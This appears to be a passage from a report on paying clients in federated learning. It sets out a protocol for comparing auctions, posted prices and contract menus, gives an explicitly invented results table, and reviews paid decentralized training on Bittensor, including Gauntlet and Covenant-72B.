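1. Fix the clients, their data, the starting model, the training algorithm and the number of rounds. Give some classes of data to only a few clients.
2. Draw the clients' costs at random and use the same draws for every scheme. Repeat the test with rare data belonging to cheap clients, to expensive ones and to a random mixture. Include cases in which the server has the wrong cost distribution.
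3. Adjust each scheme until its average spending is the same. Use separate cost draws for this, so that no scheme is tuned to the clients on which it will be tested.
4. Include random selection and a full-information benchmark, in which the server knows every client's data and cost. Pay clients exactly their costs in both.
5. Run each selection rule once with true costs and once with clients that bid or choose whatever earns them most. Then add some clients that make mistakes.
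6. Report overall accuracy, accuracy on the rare classes, total spending and the variation between runs.

For the fifth step, simulated clients can try many bids and keep the most profitable one. This is safer than relying on an equilibrium formula, which may be wrong, as FMore's is for auctions with several winners. In a truthful auction, no bid should earn a client more than a truthful one, so the search also checks whether the researchers programmed the payments correctly.

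Schemes with the same budget may spend different amounts, because a budget is only an upper limit. If one scheme spends 8 and another 50, researchers should adjust the payments until the totals match, or plot accuracy against spending for each scheme. Plotting is better when a scheme cannot use more money, for instance because it has already hired every willing client.

The comparison also needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. With five independent runs of each scheme, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. With 20 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.47 points. Using the same clients and random draws for both schemes usually reduces it further.

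### An invented set of results

Suppose 100 clients can each train for up to five rounds. Their costs per round are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The ten clients with costs between 7 and 8 hold all the training examples of two rare classes, which make up 2% of the test data. Every scheme spends 1,000. In the table, the numbers of clients and client-rounds follow from these assumptions, but the accuracies are invented.

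| Scheme | Clients taking part | Client-rounds | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, paid at cost | 100 | 200 | 84.0% | 58% |
| Cheapest first, honest bids | 63 | 316 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Cheapest first, strategic bids | 45 | 224 | 84.2% | 0% |
| Posted price of 4.47 per round | 45 | 224 | 84.2% | 0% |
| Contract menu | 80 | 200 | 83.9% | 41% |
| Full information, paid at cost | 60 | 300 | 86.3% | 72% |

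The menu offers 20 for five rounds or 8 for one round. Clients with costs of up to 3 per round choose five rounds, and those with costs between 3 and 8 choose one, so the server gets a little training from each client with rare data. In the full-information benchmark, it hires all ten of these clients for five rounds, at a total cost of 375, and spends the rest of its budget on the 50 cheapest clients.

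Overall accuracy is almost the same under random selection, the strategic auction, the posted price and the menu. But the auction and the posted price produce a model that never recognises the rare classes, because the clients that hold examples of those classes never take part.

Comparing the auction only with random selection would also hide two opposite effects. Selecting the cheapest clients raises overall accuracy by 2.2 points if they bid honestly, because the same money buys 58% more training. Strategic bidding removes almost all of this gain, because winners ask for more than their costs and the server can afford less training.

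The auction and the price give identical results here because the server knows the distribution of costs and there are many similar clients. With that many bidders, nearly every winner can ask for about 4.47 per round, which is also the price at which the server would spend its budget. The auction would have an advantage if the server didn't know the distribution. These results also don't show that menus are better in general. If the clients with rare data had costs below 3, the server would also recruit them with the price or the auction, and would get more training than with the menu.

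### Testing payments on people

To learn what payment people want, a server's operator would have to make them real offers, assigned at random, because a simulation cannot measure this. The operator could, for example, offer some phone owners nothing, some €1 a month and others €3, then compare how many join and stay. Katevas and colleagues paid all their participants, so their study of real phones cannot show how many would have taken part for less.

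The server could then train a separate model for each group. If it uses the same number of updates from every group, any difference in accuracy comes from the kinds of clients that each offer attracts, while using all the updates also includes the benefit of attracting more clients. Both comparisons need test data that covers people who refused, because a model could otherwise look accurate while performing poorly for them.

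### Systems that pay participants

No published account appears to describe a federated learning system in regular use that pays clients to train on their private data. The closest examples are networks that pay participants in cryptocurrency to train language models. The largest is Bittensor, where people earn a token called TAO for contributing models and evaluating other people's. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) puts its market value at about $2.12 billion. The network consists of subnets, each with its own task and reward rules.

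Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a payment system that they ran on Bittensor. Anyone could join, with any hardware. Gauntlet first filters out participants that are unreliable or out of sync with the others. It then measures the model's loss before and after applying a participant's update, and keeps a rating of each participant over time. It also checks for participants that copy each other's work. The participants received tokens with real monetary value and trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. After the same number of training steps, the model was competitive with a conventionally trained one, though this comparison leaves out differences in time and cost.

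Gauntlet thus pays for measured influence on the model. It can do this because it sees each participant's update, which secure aggregation would prevent.

The developer Covenant AI later used the system to train Covenant-72B, a much larger model with 72 billion parameters. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants each used eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. In each round, the system scored the updates and chose which to include. According to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, the model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B.

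These projects show that paid strangers can train a working model together. Nobody trained the same model with unpaid participants or under a different payment rule, so it is unclear how much the payment improved it. The participants also worked with public text, and their main costs were hardware and electricity. The projects therefore provide little evidence of how much a hospital or phone owner would want to be paid for training on private data.

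In 2024, participants in Subnet 9, another part of Bittensor, each trained a whole model, and the winner took the entire reward. Under such a rule, a participant with a one-in-ten chance of winning needs a prize of ten times its cost to break even. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a replacement in which participants train different layers of one model and earn tokens in proportion to their work. This makes their income steadier, but the training method changed at the same time, so a better model would not prove that the new payments were responsible.

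Other token schemes have had less testing. *MAGNET* (2026) builds a reward system and tests its individual parts, but the system has not yet run on a public network where participants might try to cheat.

Paying in tokens also exposes participants to changes in the token's price. Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 10, 2026, after a dispute over how the network was run, and Own Your Mind reports that Bittensor's token, TAO, fell by about 15%. According to Value The Markets' *Covenant AI's Departure Triggers Sharp Decline in Bittensor's TAO Token*, the company's complaints included the suspension of token payments to its subnets. A month earlier, the price had risen by nearly 90%. If a client has costs of 5 and receives tokens worth 6, a 15% fall in the token's price cuts its profit from 1 to 0.10, and a fall of more than 17% causes a loss.
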